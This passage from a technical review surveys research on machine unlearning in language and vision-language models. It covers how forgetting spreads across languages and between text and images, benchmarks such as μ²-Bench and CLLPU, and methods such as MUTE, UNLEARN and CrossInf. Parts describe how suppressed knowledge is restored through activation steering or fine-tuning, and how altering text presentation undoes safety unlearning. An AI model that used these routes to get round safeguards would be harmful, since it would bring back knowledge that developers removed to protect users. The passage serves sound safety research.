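*μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026), from the same group, makes these tests harder to pass by accident. It contains 20 questions, in 12 languages, about each of 250 invented people. In one setting, the model learns and unlearns the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, which all use the Latin alphabet; in the other, it uses Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. Each setting holds out four languages, two in Latin script and two in other scripts, whereas the group's previous test held out only Afrikaans and Spanish. The benchmark also includes a retain-only oracle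 and expresses KSS relative to it.

The researchers tested Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and LingTea, a multilingual method proposed by Choi, Min and Choo that weights languages differently. LingTea came first in 86% of the comparisons in held-out languages and 69% in trained ones. Neither a language's script nor the amount of text available in it predicted forgetting consistently across models and settings.

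The benchmark measures forgetting in every model by the average per-token probability of the correct answer and by the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judges correct. The table gives both, in percent, for Gemma in the Latin-script setting with 1% of the people forgotten.

| | Probability: trained languages | Probability: held-out | Judged correct: trained | Judged correct: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
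| Before unlearning | 100 | 56 | 100 | 77 |
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 37 | 92 | 69 |
| NPO | 48 | 26 | 83 | 68 |
| LingTea | 45 | 26 | 92 | 73 |

LingTea removed more than half of the knowledge in the held-out languages when measured by probability, but about 5% when measured by the judged answers. Both figures are correct, because a model that picks its most probable word still gives the right one as long as no other word is more probable. If the right word's probability falls from near certainty to 45% and no other word exceeds 20%, the user sees the same answer as before.

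One unlearned model in the benchmark also answered an English question in English but gave the key word, "wolves", in Spanish as "lobos". A check on the language of the whole sentence could easily miss this, and a word-overlap score would count the key word as forgotten.

### Forgetting everywhere, or in one language only

A drop in every language is a success only if the developer wanted the model to lose the fact in all of them. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* introduces a benchmark, CLLPU, that tests two goals separately. In common-goal forgetting, the model should lose the fact in all ten languages. In language-conditioned forgetting, it should lose the fact in one language and keep it in the other nine. Few developers would want language-conditioned forgetting for hazardous knowledge, and the paper presents it as a stress test of whether a method can control how far forgetting spreads.

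The facts are real but concern events after the release of Llama 3.1, the model under test. Each target fact has a closely matched neighbour that the model should keep. For example, a fact about Hurricane Helene can be paired with the same kind of fact about Hurricane Milton. The researchers taught the model the targets and their neighbours in all ten languages, then unlearned the targets in one language at a time, using retain examples in that language only.

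The table shows word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, for common-goal forgetting.

| | Targets: unlearning language | Targets: other languages | Neighbours: unlearning language | Neighbours: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retain-only oracle | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
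| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent had the lowest target scores, but it also destroyed the neighbours. Its near-zero scores are a sign of broad damage, since even the oracle gets some words right, such as the year in a date.

NPO's damage is easier to miss. The neighbours' score barely fell in the unlearning language but fell by about half in the other nine. A developer who unlearned in English and checked Hurricane Milton in English would see no problem. Someone who looked only at the targets would report excellent transfer, although the drop on the neighbours was more than half as large as the drop on the targets. The retain examples seem to have protected knowledge mainly in the language the researchers supplied them in.

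General tests don't reliably reveal this. In the language-conditioned setting, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on a multilingual reading test only from 81% to 79%, while the neighbours' score in the unlearning language fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

The benchmark paper describes common-goal forgetting as incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages than in the unlearning language. Yet even in the other languages, the averages for all six methods are below the oracle's. Individual language pairs give better evidence of incomplete forgetting. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left an English score of 0.519, while unlearning in English left a Bengali score of 0.009. Estimated roughly from the average scores before unlearning and for the oracle, residual access is about 0.56 in the first case, so more than half the knowledge remained. In the second case it is well below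 zero, so unlearning probably damaged the model's Bengali.

Language-conditioned forgetting failed more clearly. Scores on the targets should have stayed near the original 0.81 in the other nine languages, but no method kept them above 0.18.

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 invented actors and film directors, 200 in each of five European languages. The people differ between languages, so the benchmark can compare how well a method works in French and in German but can't show whether a fact forgotten in French survives in German. Its main addition is a test in which the model must forget some facts about a person and keep others. Removing hazardous knowledge poses a similar problem, because one paper may contain both a dangerous method and ordinary virology. In this test, gradient difference left a 1-billion-parameter model about equally accurate on the facts it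 should forget and the facts it should keep.

### Why some studies find strong transfer and others almost none

Whether forgetting appears across languages can depend on when researchers stop unlearning. μ²-Bench used settings that kept the probability of the retained answers at about 90% of its original level. With those settings, gradient ascent meant to make Gemma forget 3% of the people left every forget-set answer in the trained Latin-script languages correct, so there was no forgetting to transfer. The CLLPU experiments ran the same method until it had erased both the targets and their neighbours in nearly every language. Savelli and colleagues saw both outcomes with one recipe, which badly damaged their 1-billion-parameter model but barely changed the 3-billion-parameter one.

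The choice of measure can matter just as much. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into four other languages and found that most methods failed to remove facts outside the unlearning language. They used TOFU's p-value, with 0.1 as the pass mark. A model that has lost half its knowledge can fail this test as clearly as one that has lost none. They also had the models forget 20 authors, while several other studies used two, and a larger sample lets a statistical test detect smaller differences. Most methods failed even when unlearning and testing were both in English, so failure in Spanish is weak evidence about whether unlearning transfers between languages.

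Farashah and colleagues also concluded that forgetting stays mostly within one language, but they measured the change in probability. Xiang and colleagues scored meaning and reported the drop in points, which makes forgetting in other languages look small wherever the model knew little at the start. When the copy of Qwen they had taught in English unlearned in English, its Russian score fell by only 9 points, but that was more than half of its starting score of 15.

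Forgetting can spread more easily between languages when the model is better at the language being tested. Lizzo and Heck found almost no transfer between English and Spanish in Llama 2 and the original Mistral, which they classed as English-only models. They think these models had memorised the Spanish sentences without connecting them to what they had learned in English. Transfer was better in newer multilingual models, and it improved from Llama 3 to Llama 4.

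Methods also differ, but the size of the difference is hard to judge because each study stops unlearning at a different point. Only UNLEARN passed Lizzo and Heck's test across languages. This method, which they developed, identifies the directions in the weights that encode the target facts and removes them. By contrast, Farashah and colleagues found that gradient difference, one of its variants and NPO produced very similar patterns across language pairs, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. These correlations don't show whether the methods removed similar amounts, because two methods could produce the same pattern even if one removed twice as much.

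The spelling of names may help explain both the gap between scripts and some of the differences between studies. *Knowledge Beyond Language* kept every name in its English form. In Farashah and colleagues' French data, the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti became "Al-Koweïtien". After unlearning in English, the model gave a wrong prize for him in English but the right one in French. Nobody has tested how much smaller the gap between the two languages would be if the name were spelled the same in both.

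These differences can explain much of the disagreement about how far forgetting spreads, but not the disagreement about its direction. Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting generally spread better from English to other languages than the reverse, and the Bengali result fits that. Farashah and colleagues found the opposite for English and Russian. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found asymmetric transfer in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, but the pattern and size of the asymmetry varied between models. A developer therefore can't assume that English is the best or worst language to unlearn in without testing the model.

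## What happens inside the model when one language is unlearned

English unlearning sometimes left the Russian score almost intact. This is puzzling because multilingual models seem to represent much of a sentence's meaning in the same way whichever language it is in. If English and Russian questions about Orlen blue lead to the same internal representation of the glaze, unlearning its temperature in English should remove it in Russian too. The explanation depends on which parts of the model's processing the languages share and which parts unlearning changes.

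### Evidence for shared middle layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, about 30 to 40 in the models discussed here. For each token, every layer adjusts a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that the early layers convert an input into a representation that depends little on its language or format, the middle layers work on this representation, and the late layers turn the result into words.

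They tested this on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences that were professional translations of each other. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity of the two sentences' hidden states, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Hidden states tend to be similar regardless of the text, so they subtracted the similarity of mismatched sentences. In all four models, the hidden states of translations were more alike than those of mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

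Their second test used the logit lens, which takes a model's last step, converting a hidden state into next-word probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse on English text. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear dominant language, but its hidden states for translations were still similar, which suggests that languages can share a representation without using English as an intermediate.

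Anthropic found similar sharing in its own models in 2025. Its researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and looked at its features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can match to concepts. The same features for smallness and oppositeness activated each time and triggered one for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Forgetting might therefore spread more between languages in large models than in the small ones used for most unlearning experiments.

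Wu and colleagues also changed the hidden states to test whether their similarity affects the output or is only a by-product of training. Adding the difference between the hidden states for the English words "Good" and "Bad" to a middle layer made Llama 3 continue Spanish and Chinese texts more positively. The English words worked about as well as the same pair in Spanish or Chinese.

They extended the claim to other kinds of input. In the models' hidden states, "5+3" resembled "five plus three" and was closer to "two plus six" than to sums with other totals. Photographs resembled their captions in two vision-language models, and ten-second recordings resembled their labels in an audio model. The recordings were of sounds such as a duck quacking, so they don't test whether the claim holds for spoken explanations.

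The evidence for code is less direct. Wu and colleagues could not match whole functions with their descriptions, because the correspondence was too loose to show up as similar hidden states, so they looked at particular points in Python programs. After a comma in a list, the middle layers favoured the English word "and". Before a value passed to a function, they favoured the name of its role, such as "start". By adding the difference between "start" and "end" to a middle layer, the researchers could change how Llama 2 wrote up to 67% of its calls to one common function. Code and English therefore share some concepts, but nobody has shown that the number 1140 in a kiln script produces the same representation as a sentence about Orlen blue.

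### Finding a fact and putting it into words

Languages that share a model's middle layers can still differ a great deal in the last layers. Xiang and colleagues raised scores by telling models to answer in the language in which they had learned the facts. The largest gain came from the copy of Qwen that had learned in English. It scored 11 out of 100 when it answered German questions in German, but telling it to answer in English added 61 points. The same instruction added between 27 and 30 points for questions in Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The German questions had led the model to many of the facts, but it could not state them in German.

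The gain varied widely. For the copy that had learned the facts in German, asking in Russian and requesting a German answer added only 5 points. Across all 20 combinations, unlearning tended to spread further between languages when this kind of prompting helped more. The correlation was 0.50, so the prompting gain accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Shared access to the facts therefore seems to help forgetting spread, but most of the difference between language pairs has some other cause.

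### Where the hidden states change

To see what unlearning changes, Xiang and colleagues gave Qwen the same question in English and in translation and compared the hidden states at each layer. Before unlearning, the similarity stayed high through most of the model but fell sharply in the late layers, where the model prepares to answer in different languages. The similarity fell much less when they told the model to answer every question in English.

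Unlearning in English hardly changed these curves in the early and middle layers, but it did change them in the late layers. The researchers also took each question in the language the model had learned the facts in, compared its hidden states before and after unlearning, and found little change in the first two-thirds of the layers. Chinese was a partial exception, with a noticeable shift from around layer 8 to layer 18.

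Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the shared representation largely intact and mainly affects its later conversion into words. This would explain why unlearning transfers unevenly between languages. Unlearning in English would obstruct the path from the shared representation to an English answer, but would obstruct a Russian answer only where the two paths overlap.

However, the similarity curves alone can't establish this. Xiang and colleagues caution that two hidden states can point in nearly the same direction without the model retrieving the same fact from both. A hidden state also reflects the topic, the grammar and the kind of answer required, so the model could lose one kiln temperature with almost no effect on the overall similarity. A late change in the hidden states also may not come from the late layers' weights, because the unlearning updated every layer and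 small early changes can add up as the hidden state moves through the model.

Another of their comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems. They expected a model that had truly unlearned to resemble the original Qwen, which had never seen the invented authors, but their unlearned model didn't. That model was still supposed to know 198 of the authors, so even a retain-only oracle, trained on just those 198, would have differed from the original.

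### Reversing the suppression

The strongest evidence that the facts survive comes from an experiment that restored many of them. Xiang and colleagues used authors outside the forget set to estimate the general direction in which unlearning shifts a model's hidden states. Counteracting this shift while the unlearned model answered questions restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They did no further training and did not use the forgotten answers to derive the direction, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Random directions of the same size restored far less.

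A direction derived only from English questions also restored facts in the other four languages. One derived from Chinese questions also worked, and recovery on Qwen ranged from 38% in Russian to 68% in English. Facts were also recovered in Gemma models that had not learned to say "I don't know", with rates of 42% to 81% after gradient ascent, depending on the language, and 51% to 69% after NPO.

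These percentages are upper limits. Xiang and colleagues chose the intervention strength that worked best on the forgotten questions, to estimate the worst possible leak. An outsider without the answers would probably recover less and would also need access to the model's internal activity, which an open-weight model allows and a chat service normally doesn't. The model had also learned these facts recently, through fine-tuning. But even partial recovery is evidence that the facts were suppressed, because a model that had lost them completely would have had nothing to restore.

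The result also makes patchy transfer harder to explain. If the suppression is much the same in every language, English unlearning should work better in Russian than it does. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on answers varies between languages even though the direction is shared. Perhaps the model learns when to apply the suppression as well as how, and a Russian question with the author's name in Cyrillic triggers it only weakly. This is a guess, but it would fit the earlier finding that changing only the script of a Hindi question could bring an answer back.

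### Unlearning only in the shared layers

If the languages share the middle layers of the model, a developer could make all the changes there. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu built MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) on this idea. It changes the weights of only one chosen layer.

It begins by scoring each layer in two ways. The first score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether questions relate to one another in the same way in two languages. For English, build a table $K$ of how similar each question's hidden state is to every other question's, and build a matching table $L$ for Spanish. After centring both tables, treat each as one long list of numbers and take their cosine similarity:

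$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

The layer's alignment is the average CKA over all pairs of languages. The second score measures how strongly hidden states cluster by language. For pairs of questions with different meanings, it is

$$\text{LRDS} = \text{average similarity within a language} - \text{average similarity between languages}$$

An LRDS near zero means that the model's representations of two unrelated questions are hardly more alike when the questions share a language. MUTE keeps the layers whose alignment is above average and whose LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest LRDS in the model. With $\alpha = 2.5$, it kept layers 8 to 23 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

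The developer then picks a layer from this range. For RMU and SimNPO, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu take the earliest layer where alignment peaks, which was layer 9 in Llama. They argue that changing an early layer in the range affects everything after it and makes it harder for later layers to reconstruct the knowledge. They repeated their school chemistry experiment at this layer and at layer 16. The table gives accuracy in percent for RMU.

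| Language | Chemistry: before | Chemistry: layer 9 | History and law: before | History and law: layer 9 | History and law: layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 2 | 84 | 77 | 79 |
| Spanish | 74 | 2 | 66 | 63 | 64 |
| Portuguese | 74 | 1 | 58 | 56 | 59 |
| German (held out) | 68 | 1 | 58 | 49 | 56 |
| French (held out) | 78 | 1 | 63 | 57 | 60 |
| Hindi (held out) | 64 | 0 | 23 | 20 | 24 |
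| Italian (held out) | 80 | 2 | 62 | 61 | 59 |

Chemistry scores fell close to zero in all seven languages, while history and law scores fell by an average of about four points. This is far better than the same researchers' result at layer 2, which destroyed the model's ability to answer in Italian. Gradient ascent on every layer could also bring chemistry scores down to about 1%, but it cut history and law scores from 59% to 20%. Because that comparison changes both the unlearning method and the number of layers, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing one layer without testing RMU or SimNPO on all layers.

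The results also only partly support the rule for choosing the layer. Unlearning at layer 16 removed chemistry completely and did less damage than at layer 9 in every language except Italian. With SimNPO, unlearning at layer 3, which is outside the supposedly shared range, left an average of less than 1% in chemistry and 60% in history and law, compared with 0% and 59% at layer 9. On Qwen, following the rule meant using layer 19, which lowered chemistry from an average of 43% to 16% across 12 languages. Using layer 12, which was outside the range, lowered it to about 2%, but history and law fell by about 1.6 points more. A developer would probably do better to try several layers than to rely on the two scores.

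Some unlearning methods work poorly when applied to a single layer. SLUG makes one large update instead of many small ones. At layer 9 of Llama, it reduced scores in chemistry, history and law to zero. At layer 20, it left a chemistry score of 35% while almost halving the scores in history and law. RMU reduced BLOOM's chemistry score to 0% in every language, but this is weak evidence for the method because BLOOM had scored only 10% to 20% before unlearning.

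The near-zero scores are also too low to be explained by ignorance alone, since guessing would give 25%. Even the original Llama, before the researchers taught it the chemistry questions, scored only 3% to 12%, presumably because it often failed to answer in the expected form. After unlearning, the model scored 0% to 2%. RMU is designed to disrupt the model's activity on a topic, which may stop it from giving usable answers whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights.

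Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu argue that the knowledge is gone because it no longer shows up in the logit lens. At layer 9, unlearning lowered the average probability the lens gave the correct English chemistry answer from 29% to 1.5%. The original model's figure was 23%, so unlearning again pushed the probability well below the level that ignorance would produce. The logit lens reads the activity that RMU has disrupted, so it can't show what the weights could still produce if further training repaired the disruption.

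It is also unknown how much the unlearning harmed knowledge of related subjects. The retain set and the test of retained knowledge used the same history and law questions, or translations of them. Neither subject is close to chemistry, and a developer would also need to know whether the model kept its knowledge of physics and harmless parts of biology.

### Removing directions from the weights

UNLEARN, the method of Lizzo and Heck, doesn't restrict itself to a layer. It looks for a pattern in the weights. Training a model on a set of facts changes its weights mainly along a small number of directions, and the method first identifies these. It then does the same for unrelated control tasks and separates the directions that belong to the target facts from those the control tasks also use. Finally, it projects the target directions out of the weights. For a single direction $u$ of length 1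 and a weight matrix $W$, a projection has the form

$$W' = W - uu^{\top}W$$

Afterwards, the matrix can't produce any output along $u$, but its output in every direction perpendicular to $u$ is unchanged. If the target facts and the control tasks used exactly the same directions, no projection could separate them.

On the translated TOFU facts, the method did best in languages written in Latin letters. The table shows Aya 23 after unlearning 20 authors in English. The model needs a p-value above 0.1 to pass TOFU's test. The last column divides the model's overall score on knowledge it should keep by the same score before unlearning.

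| Test language | p-value | Share of retained-knowledge score kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 92% |
| Italian | 0.263 | 88% |
| Spanish | 0.248 | 81% |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 0.153 | 81% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.149 | 78% |
| Chinese characters | 0.046 | 54% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 0.040 | 65% |

The damage to other knowledge was greatest in the two cases where the model failed the forgetting test. It lost about a third of its score in Devanagari and nearly half in Chinese characters. Llama 3 showed the same pattern in Hindi, losing 31% in Devanagari. Lizzo and Heck describe the damage as minimal, which is fair for English but not for these cases.

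Lizzo and Heck also used the method to test how models store a fact across languages. They found the target directions for each language separately, then split them into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to each. When they removed the shared part, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and kept most of its other abilities. When they removed the part specific to one language, the model forgot the facts only in that language and lost a little of its general ability there.

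This suggests that a model needs both parts to state a fact. If English unlearning mostly damages the English part, the Russian answer can survive, which agrees with Xiang and colleagues' account of the late layers. It also supports the idea behind MUTE, since the common part is the better target for removing a fact from every language. But finding the common part required translating the forget set into each language, and translated examples would still lack any detail found only on an overlooked Russian page.

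Neither method has been shown to work on hazardous knowledge. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu tested theirs on school chemistry that they had taught the model through fine-tuning, and Lizzo and Heck used invented authors. Lizzo and Heck warn that procedures may not follow the same structure in the weights as simple facts, so their method may not work as well on laboratory protocols.

Neither team reports trying to restore the knowledge by further training. MUTE with RMU may be vulnerable to this, because Doshi and Stickland restored the biology scores of models unlearned with ordinary RMU by fine-tuning them on harmless web text. Projection deletes part of the weights, so it might resist retraining better, but other directions in the model could lead to the same facts. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on half of the forgotten facts in Russian, then asking for the other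 half in every language.

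## Unlearning in text and asking with images or speech

A vision-language model usually consists of a language model with two parts attached. An image encoder divides a picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A projection layer then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for its own text tokens, so that it can process the picture alongside the question. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write this as

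$$y = \mathcal{L}\big(e_T,\ \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{V}(x_I))\big)$$

where $x_I$ is the image, $\mathcal{V}$ the encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ the projection layer, $e_T$ the question in the language model's internal form, $\mathcal{L}$ the language model and $y$ the answer.

A user of such a model can type "What temperature does Orlen blue need?" or upload a photograph of a blue pot and ask what temperature its glaze needs. The typed question names the glaze, but with the photograph the model has to recognise it. A text forget set contains only examples like the typed question. Unlearning in text might still block both, since photographs and their captions have similar hidden states in some models.

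Some methods protect only against questions with images. CAGUL, which Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*, checks whether a picture shows someone who has asked for private information to be removed. If so, it alters a few image tokens to steer the model towards a refusal. CAGUL doesn't change the model's weights, so a text-only question that names the person would presumably get the original answer.

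### Learning a name from pictures or descriptions

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people and generated 100 pictures and 100 written descriptions of each. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-4b to name the people from pictures and another to name them from descriptions. Then they tested both copies on a new picture and a new description of each person.

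Both copies became almost perfect in the format they trained on but did worse in the other. In a version of the experiment that also taught the copies a favourite number for each person, the copy trained on descriptions named about 35% of the people from their pictures, while the copy trained on pictures named between 62% and 68% from their descriptions. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, scored higher in both formats, but knowledge carried over between formats at about the same rate.

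A missed photograph can therefore teach a model something that a user can retrieve by typing. The reverse also happens. When a copy had learned the names from pictures and the favourite numbers from text that linked them to the names, it gave the right number for 65% of the pictures, although no training example had paired a picture with a number.

For the unlearning test, Wen and colleagues first tried gradient ascent, but it was hard to tune and badly damaged the model, so they instead continued training with a different name for each person and measured how far accuracy on the original names fell. This overwrites a fact, which may work differently from the unlearning methods discussed so far. They tried both copies with both formats of new examples.

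Accuracy fell by similar proportions on pictures and descriptions when the new examples were in the format the copy had originally learned from. Otherwise, it fell mostly in the format of the new examples. For example, new descriptions made the copy that had learned from pictures lose the original names when given a description, but had little effect when it was given a picture.

A developer who missed a set of photographs and unlearned with text would be in the same position. The unlearning would appear to have worked when the developer tested it with typed questions, much as it did when the copy of Qwen that had learned its facts in Russian was tested in English. But Wen and colleagues tested unlearning only on a small model, and the fact they taught linked an appearance to a name, so the picture was half of the fact. Recognising contamination in a laboratory photograph is a similar task,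 but recalling a kiln temperature is less similar because the photograph only identifies the subject of the question.

### Unlearning facts about recognisable subjects

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, tested facts of this second kind, which the models had learned in pretraining. They chose 250 well-known people, landmarks, films and other subjects that two families of vision-language models could recognise from either a name or a picture. They took facts about each subject from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote two versions of every question. For example, one version asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the other shows her photograph and asks where the person in the image was born.

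They prepared the unlearning examples in the same two versions, using different photographs from those in the test. They also tested the model on 500 related subjects it was meant to retain. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percent before and after unlearning with NPO.

| Unlearned with | Asked with | Target subjects: before | Target subjects: after | Other subjects: before | Other subjects: after |
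|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1 | 49.8 | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Text | Images | 82.6 | 71.0 | 80.8 | 68.9 |
| Images | Images | 82.6 | 45.2 | 80.8 | 66.1 |
| Images | Text | 85.1 | 62.9 | 82.3 | 69.8 |

Unlearning with text removed 41% of the model's accuracy on typed questions about the targets, but only 14% of its accuracy on questions with images. Unlearning with images removed 45% of its accuracy on questions with images and 26% on typed questions. In one example, the model that had undergone text unlearning said it didn't know the exact location when the question named Taylor Swift, but correctly answered "West Reading" when given her photograph.

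In the second row, text unlearning lowered scores on questions with images by 11.6 points for the targets and 11.9 points for the subjects the model was meant to remember. The small drop on the targets may therefore be entirely general damage. With gradient ascent, scores fell 8 points for the targets and 17 for the other subjects. Image unlearning did carry over to text, where scores fell 22 points for the targets and about 12 for the other subjects.

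Liu and colleagues tried each of four unlearning methods in two ways, by updating all the weights and by training a small set of added weights. In all eight cases, forgetting carried over better from images to text than from text to images. The same was true of a model with 32 billion parameters, which they tested only by training added weights.

In the best case, the model still answered 45% of the questions about the targets correctly, so these results describe the transfer of weak unlearning. Stronger unlearning might transfer further or just do more damage. There is no retain-only oracle, a model trained without the target facts, to compare against because the facts came from pretraining.

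This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment on invented people. A model probably learns a singer's birthplace from text, since photographs seldom show it. If unlearning works equally in both formats when it uses the format in which the model learned the fact, text unlearning should have affected both kinds of question here, but it didn't. Perhaps the model learned to withhold the answer when the subject's name appeared, which it did in every text example but doesn't in a photograph. This is speculative, but it resembles the Hindi experiment, in which changing the script brought an answer back.

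Tests that use invented people also find gaps between formats. *UMU-Bench* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 653 profiles and found that existing methods often forget unevenly between typed questions and questions with images. *CLEAR* (2024), which adds portraits to TOFU's invented authors, shows that a method's results in text are a poor guide to its results with images. In text, RMU scored 0.26 on what it should forget and 0.59 on what it should keep. With images and text together, both scores were zero.

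Adding images to the forget set may cause its own problems. *MLUBench* tested successive removal requests and found that repeated unlearning in one format could degrade the whole model, apparently by disturbing the alignment between its image and text parts.

### The case for unlearning in text alone

Chakraborty and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 2024. They reasoned that every input to a vision-language model ends up in the language model, so using text to unlearn there should also cover images. They tested this on two versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The training changed only the language model. It made harmful responses to harmful requests less probable and refusals more probable, and kept the model close to the original on ordinary questions.

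Unlearning with text alone cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that a safety classifier judged harmful from 76% to 8% on one set of harmful requests with images, and from 38% to 2% on another. Unlearning with images and text together left those shares at 28% and 21% and took more than six times as long.

That comparison is weak evidence about whether images help, because the image dataset was small and contained only one kind of image, while the text dataset covered many kinds of harm. When Chakraborty and colleagues used a more varied image dataset to train the model to refuse, the shares fell to 8% and 7%, close to the results for text. They acknowledge that poor coverage probably explains the earlier weak result, and conclude that the range of harms in a dataset matters more than whether it includes images. A forget set built from a broad collection of text may therefore work better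 than one built from a narrow collection of images.

The experiment measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether it had lost any facts or only suppressed them. This explains only part of the conflict with Liu and colleagues. One method they tested only trains the model to reply "I don't know" or similar. With text examples, it lowered accuracy on typed questions about the targets from 85% to 53%, but on questions with images only from 83% to 73%. So refusals about particular facts also transferred poorly.

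The kind of target probably matters more. A request for help with a violent crime is recognisably harmful in text or in a picture, so the model can learn one rule and apply it to both. But a photograph of Taylor Swift contains nothing that marks her as a target rather than another singer. The two groups also used different models and training methods, so this explanation remains untested.

Hazardous knowledge has something in common with both cases. Text unlearning might work well against an openly dangerous request that comes with a picture, but less well when someone photographs a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. This is because the second request looks like ordinary laboratory work, and the model has to identify the hazardous subject from the image.

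### How the model combines images and text

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, extended the work on harmful requests to three models that combine images and text differently:

- LLaVA-1.5 uses a small projection layer to turn image patches into tokens, which it places beside the text tokens.
- InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 tokens before the language model receives it.
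- IDEFICS has extra layers throughout the language model that let it draw on the image repeatedly as it processes the text.

After unlearning with text, all three models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests presented as images. After unlearning with images, InstructBLIP failed to refuse only 3% of harmful typed requests, compared with 32% for IDEFICS and 40% for LLaVA. Balaji and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP's compression of images into 32 tokens ties the two formats closely together, while LLaVA's simpler design lets the language model handle them separately. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they tested only three models, which also differ in their image encoders.

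They also tried changing different parts of the models during image unlearning. Changing only the image encoder, or only the parts that connect it to the language model, had no effect on how the models answered typed requests. Forgetting carried over to typed requests only when they changed the language model itself, which supports part of Chakraborty and colleagues' argument.

In Balaji and colleagues' tests, text unlearning transferred better than image unlearning, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for facts. This may be because of how each direction was tested. The images used to test text unlearning contained written requests, so the model could read much the same words as in the text examples, which it could not do with a photograph of a landmark. To test image unlearning, Balaji and colleagues wrote 72 typed requests, some phrased as academic questions or fiction, which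 may have been harder to recognise as harmful. Liu and colleagues asked the same questions in both formats, so their result is the better guide to how forgetting of facts transfers.

The success with text unlearning was also fragile, because changing how text was visually presented restored much of the unlearned behaviour. This may be because the unlearning mainly changed the model's outputs. In LLaVA, text unlearning cut compliance with harmful image requests from 86% to 1%, but the hidden states representing harmful images hardly changed, with a CKA similarity to the original model of 0.95.

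#### Choosing which parts to change

To improve transfer, Balaji and colleagues developed CrossInf, which needs a forget set in one format and a small set of probe examples in the other. It treats each trainable component of each layer as a separate block and estimates how strongly updating that block on the forget examples would affect the model's behaviour on the probes. The developer then updates only the highest-scoring blocks during unlearning. The method never trains on the probes.

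The table shows results, in percent, for typed requests after unlearning with images. A response counts as "not refused" if it contains nothing from a list of standard refusal phrases. The "judged harmful" columns come from LlamaGuard, a safety classifier.

| Model | Not refused: before | Not refused: ordinary unlearning | Not refused: CrossInf | Judged harmful: before | Judged harmful: ordinary unlearning | Judged harmful: CrossInf |
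|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 100.0 | 31.9 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 |

CrossInf appears to have nearly solved the problem when LlamaGuard judges the responses, but to have changed little when refusals are counted. Balaji and colleagues favour LlamaGuard for LLaVA, because the model often produced broken text that was useless but didn't count as a refusal. However, when three people judged a sample of responses, LlamaGuard had missed 49% of those they considered unsafe, and 74% of the unsafe ones produced after unlearning. There were also only 72 requests, so the fall from 13.9% to 1.4% is a change from ten harmful responses to one. CrossInf may well help, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

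CrossInf needs probes in the second format, so it is most useful to a developer who already knows which format the forget set lacks. Writing a few dozen probes would still take much less work than building a full image forget set.

### Removing a speaker, removing a fact

Unlearning research on speech has mostly pursued a different goal. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes earlier work as focused mainly on speakers' attributes and individual recordings. For instance, a person may want a company to delete their voice from its training data, regardless of what they said.

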